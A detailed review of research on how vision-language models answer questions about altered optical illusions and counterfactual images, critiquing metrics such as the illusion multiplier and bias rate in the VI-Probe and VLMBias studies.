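For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer about as often on the controls as on the illusions. They include the Kanizsa figure, whose control had the cuts turned outward, and the Ouchi pattern, whose control had no contrast in orientation. Another is the Fraser spiral, a set of separate circles that look like a spiral because they are drawn with a twisted pattern. Watanabe removed the twist, and the models still called the figure a spiral. A fourth is the Pinna-Brelstaff figure, whose rings seem to turn when a viewer moves towards them. Its control lacked the light and dark edges that cause this. For the Fraser, Pinna-Brelstaff and Ouchi figures, the models gave the illusion answer to at least 94% of the controls in every setting.

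For the Kanizsa illusion at level 0, Sonnet reported a triangle more often on the controls than on the real illusion, by 37 percentage points without reasoning and 45 with it. Simply failing to notice the change would not account for this gap, and Watanabe does not explain it.

The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, is a still pattern of coloured rings that seem to turn. The order of light and dark within the rings determines the direction in which they seem to turn. In Watanabe's control, the order alternates and people see no motion, but the models reported rotation in 92% to 100% of calls. On the real illusions, Haiku gave the same direction regardless of the order, so it seems to have used only the figure's overall shape. Sonnet with reasoning gave the direction predicted by the order, with a D of 0.99 at level 0, so it must have used the details of those images, even though it also reported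 rotation in the control.

When asked how the snakes looked, the Claude models seem to have recited the textbook statement that they appear to rotate. GPT-4o made the opposite error on the altered Ebbinghaus figure, where it was asked about the circles' actual sizes and recited that they are equal. A textbook description of an illusion covers both what is there and how it looks, so reciting it can produce either error.

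Recitation does not explain the results for every figure. The scintillating grid, in which dark dots seem to flash where grey lines cross, is about as famous as the others. Yet at level 0, the illusion answer appeared in about 1% of cases or fewer in three of the four settings.

### The combination Watanabe did not test

Watanabe's reversed figures are still illusions. Swapping the rings of the Ebbinghaus figure makes the other circle look bigger, but the two circles are still equal. Only his control images contain real differences in size, length or brightness. For these properties, his design therefore covers three of the four possible combinations and omits illusion figures with a real difference.

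| | Targets equal | Targets differ by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Inducers present | Normal and reversed figures | Not tested |
| Inducers removed | Controls | Controls with a real difference |

Watanabe's results don't include altered illusions, on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 failed, so they can't show whether the Claude 5.5 models measure the targets in famous figures or repeat a memorized answer.

The yes-or-no controls come closer to the missing test. A Kanizsa figure with its cuts turned outward still resembles the classic one but produces no illusion, so it is effectively an altered illusion. The failures on such figures suggest that current models still give memorized answers when a picture looks familiar enough. But those questions were about appearance, so the failures don't show how the models would answer a question about the physical sizes of unequal circles with rings around them.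 That test would be easy to run because Watanabe's drawing program is public and lets users set the sizes of the parts.

### Tests of altered illusions on newer models

Sun and colleagues gave altered Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures to GPT-5 and to the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025. A 2026 competition, the DataCV challenge, was based on these figures. Teams tried to make models answer correctly without retraining them, and the competition produced most of the later results.

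Claude Opus 4.6 appears to be the newest model with published results on altered illusions. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked it plain yes-or-no questions about a small sample of original and altered figures. It answered 62.75% correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. The paper gives the sample size as 63 images, although the percentage fits 32 correct answers out of 51. It doesn't report a separate plain-question score for the altered figures. It does report scores of 98.57% on originals and 82.38% on altered figures for a system that edited the images and gave the model special instructions, but these don't show how the model performs unaided.

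Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, tested models from Google's Gemini Flash family, mainly Gemini 3 Flash. Without tools, accuracy was near-perfect on the originals and "well below chance" on the altered figures, though they give no numbers. They blame the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one. They doubt that the models have inherited human susceptibility to illusions, because the models err in only one direction. A stronger reason for doubt is that the models got the originals right, whereas a model fooled in the way people are would call the equal circles in them unequal.

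A leaderboard from the competition, reprinted in *Beyond Shortcuts* (2026), lists teams rather than models. Six of the nine teams scored higher on originals than on altered figures, one of them with 83.33% on originals and 34.76% on altered figures. The top overall score was 71.67%, far below the 90.48% that Zha and colleagues report for second place, so the two papers probably describe different rounds.

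*SABRE* (2026) reports that a newer Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 60.3% on Vo and colleagues' whole test set. That set mixes altered illusions with other counterfactual images, so the overall score doesn't show how well the model did on the illusions. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 on altered versions of the Ebbinghaus or Müller-Lyer figures.

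In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) responded to the memory problem by using 650 unedited photographs of real scenes instead of famous illusion figures, citing the studies by Ullman and by Shinozaki and colleagues. GPT-5.5 answered 59.22% of their questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.39%. Models are less likely to recite a memorized answer when shown these photographs, but without altered versions there is no way to check whether a correct answer depended on the picture.

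The distinction between physical and appearance questions also applies outside illusions. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests a model from the GPT-6 generation on photographs with mirrors and glass. In one photograph, five cats are visible but only four are present, because one appears both directly and in a mirror. The benchmark has separate questions about how many cats are visible, how many exist, how many are reflections and how many appear both ways. "Appearance" has a slightly different meaning here, since the reflections are in the picture and there is no famous answer that a model could give instead of describing them.

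The best of 40 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question about a photographed target correctly in 13.36% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.38%, and five people averaged 95.98%. Much of the models' failure is ordinary trouble with counting, but they did worse when they had to work out which appearances belonged to the same object. GPT-6 Astra's normalised error was 24.87 for visible appearances and 37.72 for objects, where lower is better. Models did markedly better when Lu and colleagues put the related questions in one prompt.

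## Changing an illusion by degrees, with matched controls

Sun and colleagues varied the size of the alteration in ten steps in their test set, VI-Probe, and repeated every step without the inducers. They released the study in January 2026.

VI-Probe covers 27 illusions (11 of size or length, 7 of brightness or colour, and 9 of orientation), compared with six in the illusion task of Vo and colleagues' test set. The download page, *VI Probe* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists 290 original illusions and ten altered versions of each. Every original and altered image has a matching control. The set therefore includes unequal circles with rings, the combination missing from Watanabe's study. Some versions have guide marks drawn over the figure, and one version of the questions includes an instruction to ignore prior knowledge.

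All 15 models date from 2025. Three came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google, and the other seven were open Qwen models from Alibaba. Each model had to write out its reasons and then answer 1 for yes or 0 for no.

### Asking every question both ways

Sun and colleagues asked two opposite questions about each image, such as whether two circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes. For an altered Ebbinghaus figure, the right answers are "No" and "Yes". A model can give four combinations of answers.

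| "Are they the same?" | "Are they different?" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Both right |
| Yes | No | Coherent but wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory |
| No | No | Contradictory |

*Polarity-flip consistency* is the share of pairs in which the two answers are opposites. *Polarity-flip accuracy* is the share in which both answers are right. The right answers are always opposites, so opposite answers are either both right or both wrong. Subtracting accuracy from consistency therefore gives the share of pairs that are *coherent but wrong*.

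The second question distinguishes a model that says "Yes" to everything from one that recites "they are the same". For 25 of the 27 illusions, the right answer about the original is "Yes", so the two models would score alike if asked only one question. In VI-Probe, which asks both, a model that always says "Yes" gets no pair right. Wang and Wang asked only one question per image. They describe the failure as a tendency to answer "Yes", but a tendency to answer "same" would produce the same results.

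GPT-5 mostly fails by answering "same." Sun and colleagues report that 92.32% of its answer pairs were consistent, with 61.24% right and 31.08% consistent but wrong. The 61.24% averages GPT-5's accuracy on the four kinds of image, weighting each equally. Even if every contradictory pair came from the altered illusions, GPT-5 would still have consistently called at least 65% of those figures the same. (Another table in the paper lists GPT-5's consistency as 82.51%, with no explanation of the difference.) Qwen2.5-VL-3B more often contradicted itself, giving the same answer to both questions nearly half the time, and Sun and colleagues think a model like that can't be tested reliably.

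All the accuracies below require both answers to be right. A model that answered each question at random would score 25%, while one that guessed at random whether the circles match, and answered both questions accordingly, would score 50%.

### The illusion multiplier

To separate the effect of the inducers from ordinary trouble with altered pictures, Sun and colleagues calculate an *illusion multiplier*, R:

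R = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered illusions| / (|accuracy on controls for originals − accuracy on controls for altered illusions| + 0.001)

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% on the originals to 4.45% on the altered illusions, a drop of 87.27 percentage points. On the controls it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31 points. Dividing the first drop by the second gives an R of 1.97, so the drop was about twice as large with inducers as without them.

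Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.52% on the originals and 50.66% on the altered illusions, a difference of 5.14 points. Its accuracy on the controls fell 22.24 points, from 83.79% to 61.55%. Its R is 5.14 / 22.24 = 0.23.

| Model | Originals | Altered illusions | Controls for originals | Controls for altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.24% | 8.97% | 93.45% | 30.38% | 1.24 |
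| GPT-5 Nano | 46.21% | 47.41% | 55.86% | 66.14% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.69% | 26.17% | 88.97% | 45.10% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52.07% | 42.00% | 82.07% | 46.72% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.69% | 23.14% | 88.97% | 30.34% | 0.81 |
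| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% | 15.55% | 89.31% | 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues use R to propose three patterns. An R well above 1 indicates *memory override*, in which the model gives a remembered answer despite what the image shows. They place GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in this group. An R of about 1 indicates that memory and perception compete, with neither fully prevailing, which they believe happens in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An R below 1 indicates weak vision, because the model already does badly on altered pictures without inducers. All seven Qwen models fall in this group, and none got more than 30.34% of the altered controls right.

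Claude Haiku 4.5 also has a low R, but Sun and colleagues explain it differently. They argue that Haiku relies on the picture more than on memory, citing its good scores on the controls. GPT-5 Nano has an even lower R, which they attribute to limited perception, although it scored higher on the altered controls than any other model. A low R could therefore mean either that a model relies on the picture or that it perceives the picture poorly.

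The best evidence of memory in GPT-5 is its drop in accuracy when the inducers were added, which doesn't depend on R. It answered 52.24% of the altered controls correctly, but only 4.45% once they included the inducers. GPT-5 detected many of the differences in the controls, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. The inducers might have made the comparison harder by cluttering the picture, in which case GPT-5 could have answered "same" whenever it was unsure.

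Another test makes memory a more likely explanation. Sun and colleagues showed models only the inducers from the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, such as two rings with nothing in the middle, and asked the usual questions. GPT-5's answers to the two questions consistently meant "same" for every image, although there were no target circles or lines to compare. Models had to answer 1 or 0, so they couldn't say that the targets were missing, but they could have answered "No" to both questions.

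### Sensitivity and default answer

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have very different values of R but the same average accuracy on illusions, 48.09%. The models differ mainly in their *default answer*, which is the answer a model gives regardless of the image. This is separate from *sensitivity*, which is how much the answer changes when the image does. Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, between an observer's ability to tell two stimuli apart and a preference for one response.

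Consider a model that never contradicts itself. Let s(O) be the share of originals it calls the same, and s(A) the share of altered illusions it calls the same. Its accuracy is s(O) on the originals and 1 − s(A) on the altered illusions, so:

sensitivity = s(O) − s(A)

average accuracy = 50% + sensitivity / 2

accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered illusions = s(O) + s(A) − 100%

The last line measures the default answer. It is 100 points for a model that always says "same", −100 for one that always says "different", and 0 for one that says each half the time regardless of the picture. All three models have a sensitivity of zero and an average accuracy of 50%. An average near 50% on paired questions is therefore what a self-consistent model would score if it ignored the difference between the images, whatever its default answer. Two independent guesses would produce 25%.

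R divides one accuracy gap by another, so for a self-consistent model it compares the strength of the default answer with and without inducers. It doesn't measure how much sensitivity the inducers remove, and average accuracy is better for that. Adding inducers lowered GPT-5's average accuracy from 74.40% to 48.09% and Haiku's from 72.67% to 48.09%. The losses were similar, although only GPT-5 almost always answered "same".

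Real models do contradict themselves, which complicates the comparison. A contradictory pair counts as wrong, so it lowers the average even if the model has some sensitivity. Haiku contradicted itself in about 31% of its pairs overall. If many of those pairs were about altered illusions, Haiku called fewer of those figures the same than its accuracy suggests, and it was more sensitive than its 48.09% average implies. The paper gives only the accuracy for each kind of image, without the numbers of "same", "different" and contradictory pairs needed to check this.

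Haiku's results on the Ebbinghaus figure show why a high score on altered illusions isn't enough. It got 96% of the altered figures right, more than any other model, and Sun and colleagues cite this as an example of a small model outperforming larger models in the same family. But it got none of the originals right. A model that called every pair of circles different would get similar scores, with 0% on the originals and 100% on the altered figures.

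But without rings, Haiku got 64% of the equal pairs and 95% of the unequal pairs right, so it wasn't simply calling all circles different. The rings made it more likely to answer "different". This could mean that it was reporting how the figure looks to people, or that rings make the circles' sizes harder for the model to compare. Either way, its low R doesn't show that it was judging the targets accurately.

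The DataCV Challenge (2026) is a simpler example because it asked only one question per image, so a model could not contradict itself. It asked entrants to maximise accuracy while staying sensitive to controlled changes, and the leaderboard in *Beyond Shortcuts* ranks them by average accuracy. The eighth-place team got 74.76% of originals and 42.38% of altered figures right, a sensitivity of 17 points. The ninth-place team got 54.76% and 59.52%, a sensitivity of 14 points. The winner's sensitivity was 43 points. The eighth- and ninth-place systems were almost equally insensitive to the alterations, but the eighth-place system strongly preferred one answer, while the ninth-place system slightly preferred the other.

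### Large models and their smaller siblings

Sun and colleagues conclude that several flagship models rely on memory more than smaller models from the same company do. R falls from 1.97 for GPT-5 to 0.12 for GPT-5 Nano, from 1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.28 for Flash-Lite, and from 1.01 for the two larger Claude models to 0.23 for Haiku. When the images were altered most strongly, GPT-5 ranked second of the 15 models on the controls and last on the illusions.

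The accuracies support the narrower conclusion that the larger models in these three families answered "same" more often when a figure looked like a famous illusion. This is consistent with better memory, since a model must recognise a figure before it can reproduce a memorised answer. But the larger models did not always lose the most accuracy when the inducers were added. Haiku's average fell by 24.59 points, Opus's by 21.33 and Sonnet's by 18.60. Another weakness of the ranking on altered illusions is that a model that always answered "different" would come first.

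The trend is also less regular among the three Qwen3-VL models, where the middle-sized one has the highest R. In the supplement, Sun and colleagues report results for two pairs of older models on the size illusions only, and R is higher for the smaller model in each pair. It is 1.45 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.15 for GPT-4o Mini and 1.04 for GPT-4o. They nevertheless cite these values as evidence that greater capacity increases reliance on memory, although R would indicate the opposite.

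### Where R breaks down

GPT-4o Mini's R of 1.15 is misleading for another reason. The formula ignores whether a model did better on the original illusions or the altered ones. GPT-4o Mini got 19.83% of the original size illusions right and 66.94% of the altered ones, where the familiar answer is wrong. The formula counts this gap of 47.11 points as if the model had done better on the originals, then divides it by the gap of 40.90 points on the controls. The resulting R would usually be read as memory override, even though the model seldom gave the remembered answer.

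R is also hard to interpret when a model does badly on the altered controls. Suppose a model answers "same" to every picture. It gets all of the originals and none of the altered figures right, with or without inducers, so its R is almost exactly 1. An R near 1 is supposed to indicate competition between memory and perception, but this model uses neither the targets nor the inducers.

A model with weak vision could still have memorised famous illusions thoroughly. If it already answers "same" to most of the altered controls, adding inducers can hardly make it do so more often, and R will stay near or below 1. R is also limited because no accuracy gap can exceed 100 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has a gap of 69 points on the controls, so its R can't exceed 1.45 even if it answers from memory. Its low R shows that it did badly on the controls, but doesn't rule out memorised answers when inducers are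 present.

A very low R also doesn't mean that illusions and controls had similar effects. Qwen2.5-VL-3B declined by 8 points on the illusions and 64 on the controls, though Sun and colleagues describe the declines as nearly identical. Identical declines would give an R of 1, but the paper reports 0.13.

Averaging over 27 illusions hides further differences. The table shows the results for the Müller-Lyer figure. Its last column covers arrowheads shown without lines.

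| Model | Originals | Altered illusions | Equal lines, no arrowheads | Unequal lines, no arrowheads | Arrowheads alone, "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 3% | 100% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 61% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 32% | 73% |
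| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of memory override here, although its overall R puts it among the models in which memory and perception compete. It detected 94% of the differences between bare lines but almost none when the lines had arrowheads. Its R for this figure alone is about 16, compared with about 2 for GPT-5. Qwen2.5-VL-32B called nearly everything the same, and its R of about 1.06 would also suggest competition between memory and perception.

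Qwen3-VL-235B fit none of the three patterns. It was almost perfect on the originals and the altered illusions but missed two-thirds of the differences between bare lines. Sun and colleagues suggest that it used the figure's geometric structure, and the arrowheads may have made the line ends easier to locate. The same model scored 0% on the altered Ebbinghaus figure. The three patterns are therefore better treated as descriptions of how a model behaves on particular figures than as properties of a model or of a company's models.

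### What the strength of an alteration means

Sun and colleagues report that as the strength of the alteration increased, accuracy on the controls fell from 70% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 70% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.1. This is the opposite of what one would expect, because a larger difference should be easier to see, at least when there are no inducers.

The supplement doesn't define the variable it calls "perturbation strength". In the released data, the strength for the altered Müller-Lyer figures runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1 but skips 1.0, so it is probably the length of one line divided by the length of the other, with 1.0 meaning that they are equal. If so, 0.9 and 1.1 are the smallest alterations, and 0.5 and 1.5 are the largest. Accuracy on the controls should then be lowest in the middle of the scale and high at both ends.

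The scale in the paper might instead run from large differences to small ones, which would explain why accuracy on the controls fell. But Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on the altered illusions rose from 22% to 40% over the same range, so it would have done better as the difference shrank. Neither direction explains both results. Combining different illusions could also have distorted the curves, since changes in length, brightness and angle have no common unit.

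Other numbers in the paper conflict with each other. Sun and colleagues write that GPT-5 stayed between 0% and 5% on altered illusions at every strength, but also that OpenAI's leading models scored 45% to 55% at strengths of plus and minus 0.5. GPT-5 cannot have scored 45% at two of the ten strengths, because its average over all ten was 4.45%. They also describe the gap between GPT-5's control and illusion scores as a constant 62 points or so, which is impossible if the control score fell to 25%. The low average still shows that GPT-5 missed nearly all the alterations, including large ones. The published curves are too unreliable to show how any model's accuracy depends on the size of the difference.

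If strength is a ratio of lengths, some of the alterations also work against the illusion. Lengthening the Müller-Lyer line that already looks longer makes the difference more obvious, but shortening it slightly may make the two lines look equal to a person even though they aren't. Answering "same" for such an image would be a human-like mistake rather than a sign of memory. Only the smaller alterations could have this effect, so it wouldn't explain GPT-5's 1% on the altered Müller-Lyer figures.

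### The human detection threshold

Sun and colleagues also collected human judgments on some of the images and marked the strength at which people detected the alteration about 95% of the time. They report that most models failed on the illusions at strengths below this threshold, while keeping "reasonable accuracy" on controls of the same strength. Many models still failed well above the threshold.

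The failures beyond the threshold matter most, because GPT-5 still answered "same" where people almost always notice the difference. The comparison supports the claim that these images were a fair test.

It is weaker evidence that the models could detect the differences themselves. That evidence has to come from the controls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 94% without arrowheads and 1% with them are much more informative. Sun and colleagues also conclude that some models match or exceed people on the controls, but they don't report human accuracy. They also don't state how many people took part, or whether these people had to spot a change between two pictures or judge whether two targets in one picture matched. Without a definition of strength, the threshold can't be converted into a difference in length or size.

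## Counting the parts of familiar things that have been altered

Most questions about altered illusions allow only "yes" or "no". If the right answer is "no", the only wrong answer is "yes", which is also the textbook answer, so a mistake doesn't show whether the model recited that answer or guessed. Counting questions are more informative because they allow different wrong answers. When a picture shows a dog with five legs, a model that answers "four" may be reciting what it knows about dogs, while one that answers "six" has miscounted.

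Vo and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, named their test set VLMBias. Six of its seven tasks ask for a number. For each question, they wrote down in advance the answer that would be right for the familiar version. The *bias rate* is the share of all answers that match it, so every answer to a counting question falls into one of three groups:

accuracy + bias rate + other errors = 100%

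### Making and checking the pictures

| Task | What differs from the familiar version | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg on a bird or mammal | 273 |
| Logos | Extra stripes, curves, circles, points or prongs in a shoe or car logo | 207 |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many or too few | 120 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or swapped at the start of a game of chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) | 144 |
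| Game boards | One row or column too many or too few on a chess, xiangqi, Sudoku or Go board | 84 |
| Optical illusions | Targets that really differ, in half of the images | 396 |
| Invented grids | One cell that breaks the pattern of the others | 168 |

The 1,392 images consist of 464 different pictures, each at three sizes. Half of the illusion images are unaltered originals.

For the animals, Vo and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then made four attempts at adding a leg. The researchers checked the results and kept one picture per species if it clearly showed three legs on a bird or five on a mammal, which left 23 birds and 68 mammals. They used GPT-4o to draw the altered logos and pasted the car logos onto pictures of cars by hand. They drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids with code,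 which let them control the number of parts exactly.

Image generators also have priors, which made some pictures hard to produce. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

The logo task was deliberately difficult. In early trials, some models, including o4-mini, correctly counted four stripes in an altered Adidas logo on a white background. Vo and colleagues then put the logos on shoes and cars, expecting the surroundings to prompt the familiar answer. The scores therefore measure counting in a setting chosen to mislead the models, and are weak evidence of how well models count stripes in general.

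The questions were as neutral as possible. Each image came with two versions of the counting question, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The questions about Nike logos referred to "stylized curves" and didn't mention Nike. Many earlier tests, including *HallusionBench*, had mentioned the familiar object or fact in the question, so their wording could have caused some of the models' mistakes.

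### What the five models answered

Vo and colleagues first showed the models 66 unaltered pictures, covering every task except the grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100%. This confirms that they recognised the subjects and knew how many parts each usually has, but not that they could count those parts.

On VLMBias itself, the five models averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were prior-matching. Both averages give the seven tasks equal weight.

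| Task | Average accuracy | Best of the five models | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 9.52% (GPT-4.1) | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 9.31% (o4-mini) | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 14.58% (o4-mini) | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 44.10% (o4-mini) | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 4.76% (o4-mini) | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions, originals included | 50.87% | 54.29% (Sonnet 3.7) | 49.05% |
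| Invented grids | 22.44% | 34.52% (Sonnet 3.7) | 43.45% |

On the animals, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.7 gave the usual number of legs every time. Accuracy on logos was 17.57% for shoes but 0.44% for cars, perhaps because the logo takes up a much smaller part of a picture of a car. Models were better at counting the stars on flags (11.79%) than the stripes (4.52%), which touch each other. On chess pieces, the three models that reason before answering scored between 27% and 44%, while GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 scored below 10%.

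A high bias rate doesn't always mean that the model could have counted correctly. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and no model got any of the altered Go boards right. Telling 18 or 20 lines from 19 takes careful counting, and a model that can't do it does best to answer 19, because nearly all Go boards have 19 lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.26% on plain grids in the earlier test from which Vo and colleagues adapted this task. That is some evidence that the models can count rows and columns, though it comes from a different model and different grids.

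The animals are better evidence, because they have only five legs to count and the legs are large. Vo and colleagues also report that a simple classifier could determine the number of legs from the activations of one small open model that nearly always answered "four".

Average accuracy was 15.43% on the smallest images and 18.28% on the largest, so low resolution explains few of the mistakes. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 every question five times, the models gave their most common answer about 93% of the time. At least one of the five answers was right for only 26.55% of the questions, so most of the mistakes were not random.

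A third question asked about the familiar version, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all the originals but for only 25.11% of the altered images. Some of these questions are debatable. Vo and colleagues count "Yes" as wrong when the question is whether a shoe with four stripes has an Adidas logo, but a person might reasonably call it an Adidas logo with a mistake in it.

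In another test, the models saw the normal and the altered animal side by side and were asked whether the two had the same number of legs. They correctly answered "No" in only 11.76% of cases, even though the question prompted them to compare the animals. But every pair differed, so the test didn't measure how much their answers would change for two animals that matched.

### The illusion task and its average of 50%

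The illusion task has to be considered separately because it includes originals as well as altered versions. The models answered correctly on 78.02% of the originals and 23.74% of the altered versions, an average of 50.87%.

Every question in this task asks whether two things are equal, parallel or aligned, so the right answer is "Yes" for all the originals and "No" for all the altered versions. The models answered "Yes" to about 78% of the originals and 76% of the altered versions. Their sensitivity, the difference between these two rates, was less than 2 percentage points. Their average accuracy was near 50% because altering the figures hardly changed their answers.

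| Model | Originals right | Altered versions right | Sensitivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.16% | 26.52% | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.68% | 65.91% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.17% | 5.05% | −2.8 |
| o3 | 91.67% | 9.09% | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 90.40% | 12.12% | 2.5 |

Sonnet 3.7 mostly answered "No" to both kinds of figure, so it differed from the others mainly in its default answer. Its sensitivity was the highest of the five models, but still low.

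The average also combines illusions that produced different errors. For the vertical-horizontal illusion, Vo and colleagues report that the models behaved more like people, getting the original wrong and the altered version right instead of repeating the textbook answer.

Including the original illusions also raises the average accuracy over the seven tasks from about 13% to 17.05% and lowers the bias rate from about 80% to 75.70%. For comparison, a model that always gave the familiar answer would score 50% on the illusion task and 0% on the other six, for an average of 7%.

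### Names and backgrounds

If the models answer from memory, they should do worse when the subject is made easier to recognise and better when it is made harder. Vo and colleagues tested both predictions.

The researchers first added a strip to the top of each image naming its subject, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion". The rest of the image stayed the same, and the name doesn't indicate how many stripes or legs the picture shows. Average accuracy still fell by 4.49 percentage points, to 12.56%. It fell most for o3 and o4-mini, by more than 6 points each.

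Naming the object in the question had a similar effect. Vo and colleagues tested Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini with questions that said, for example, "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle". Average accuracy fell by 4.75 percentage points. The largest drop was o4-mini's on chess pieces, from 44.10% to 15.62%.

Removing the background had a much larger effect. Vo and colleagues cut the animals and logos out of their surroundings. The drawn figures have no background in the ordinary sense, so they removed the surrounding elements or changed them until the picture looked quite different from the familiar one. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

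| | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 17.05% | 38.14% | +21.09 |
| Prior-matching answers | 75.70% | 35.12% | −40.58 |
| Other errors | 7.25% | 26.74% | +19.49 |

Without the background, the models gave the familiar number much less often. About half of that drop was matched by a rise in correct answers and the other half by a rise in other errors, whose share can be calculated from the two published figures. Because the models still often miscounted, some of their mistakes on the full pictures may have hidden a weakness in counting.

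Removing the background could also have made the parts easier to locate, so the 21 points don't measure the influence of the prior alone. The loss caused by the added names is smaller but easier to interpret, because the picture of the subject didn't change. Together, the results support the idea that models give the familiar answer because they recognise the subject.

### Expectations that come from the picture

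Vo and colleagues invented grids to test whether a misleading expectation has to come from training. The grids were designed from scratch, so the models could not have learned from any website how many marks each cell should contain.

The grids range from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 cells, and each cell contains either dots, as on dice, or tally marks. Cells along the edge contain one mark, and the number rises by one with each step towards the centre. In a 6-by-6 grid, for example, cells in the outer ring have one mark, those in the next ring have two and the four in the middle have three. One cell that is not on the edge breaks this pattern. It has one tally mark too many or too few, or one of its dots is missing or has become a triangle, square or star. The model has to report how many lines or circles are in that cell, which the question identifies by a label such as C3.

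The models were right 22.44% of the time. Another 43.45% of their answers, or 56% of their mistakes, gave the number that the pattern predicts. Vo and colleagues conclude that the surrounding cells influenced what the models reported about the odd cell.

Another explanation is that the models counted the dots in the wrong cell. Cell C3 is one of the four in the middle of the 6-by-6 grid. If C3 has two dots and a model instead counts the three in the neighboring cell, D3, it will answer "three", as the pattern predicts. A model could also get that answer by counting a triangle as one of the dots. Ruling out these explanations would require knowing how well the models read a given cell when the grid has no pattern, but the grids were the only task that Vo and colleagues did not check with unaltered pictures. The result is consistent with an expectation formed from the image, but it is weaker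 evidence than the results on animals and logos.

### How well people count the same legs

Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on the animals. Each person saw ten pictures, half of them altered, and chose the number of legs from a list. They could read the question beforehand and take as long as they liked to answer, but the picture disappeared after a fixed time.

| Viewing time | People | Right on unaltered animals | Right on altered animals | Usual number of legs reported for altered animals |
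|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 93.33% | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 98.75% | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 28 | 97.86% | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 100% | 93.75% | 5.00% |

People also made the prior-matching mistake when they had only a fifth of a second, but almost never when they had two seconds. The extra legs are therefore easy to see, and the models' 2.12% accuracy can't be due to unclear pictures. The conditions weren't quite equal, though. Half of the pictures were altered, so people could learn during the session to watch for extra legs. They also picked from a list of options, while the models had to produce a number.

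The paper's conclusion gives human accuracy on the whole benchmark as about 45% to 96%. But the appendix describes a human study only for animal legs, where accuracy on altered pictures ranged from 50.00% to 93.75%. The 96% figure probably comes from the two-second group's average over altered and unaltered pictures, which was 96.88%. There are no human results for the other six tasks, so we don't know which ones people would find hard. The Go boards would probably be hard, since few people could count 20 lines in two seconds.

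### Scores since 2025

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which averaged 30.72% accuracy. It got 84.72% of the questions about chess pieces right, and this task alone accounts for more than half of its lead over o4-mini. It scored 4.76% on animals, 14.95% on logos and 48.48% on illusions. They also added xAI's Grok 4, which gave fewer prior-matching answers than GPT-5 (54.32%, against 57.36%) but had an accuracy of only 17.71%, because more of its answers were wrong in other ways.

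AI companies have since begun to report VLMBias scores for their own models. The Chinese company ByteDance published results in ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and on *Seed2.0*, a web page about its next generation of models.

| Model | VLMBias score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | Vo and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | ByteDance Seed |
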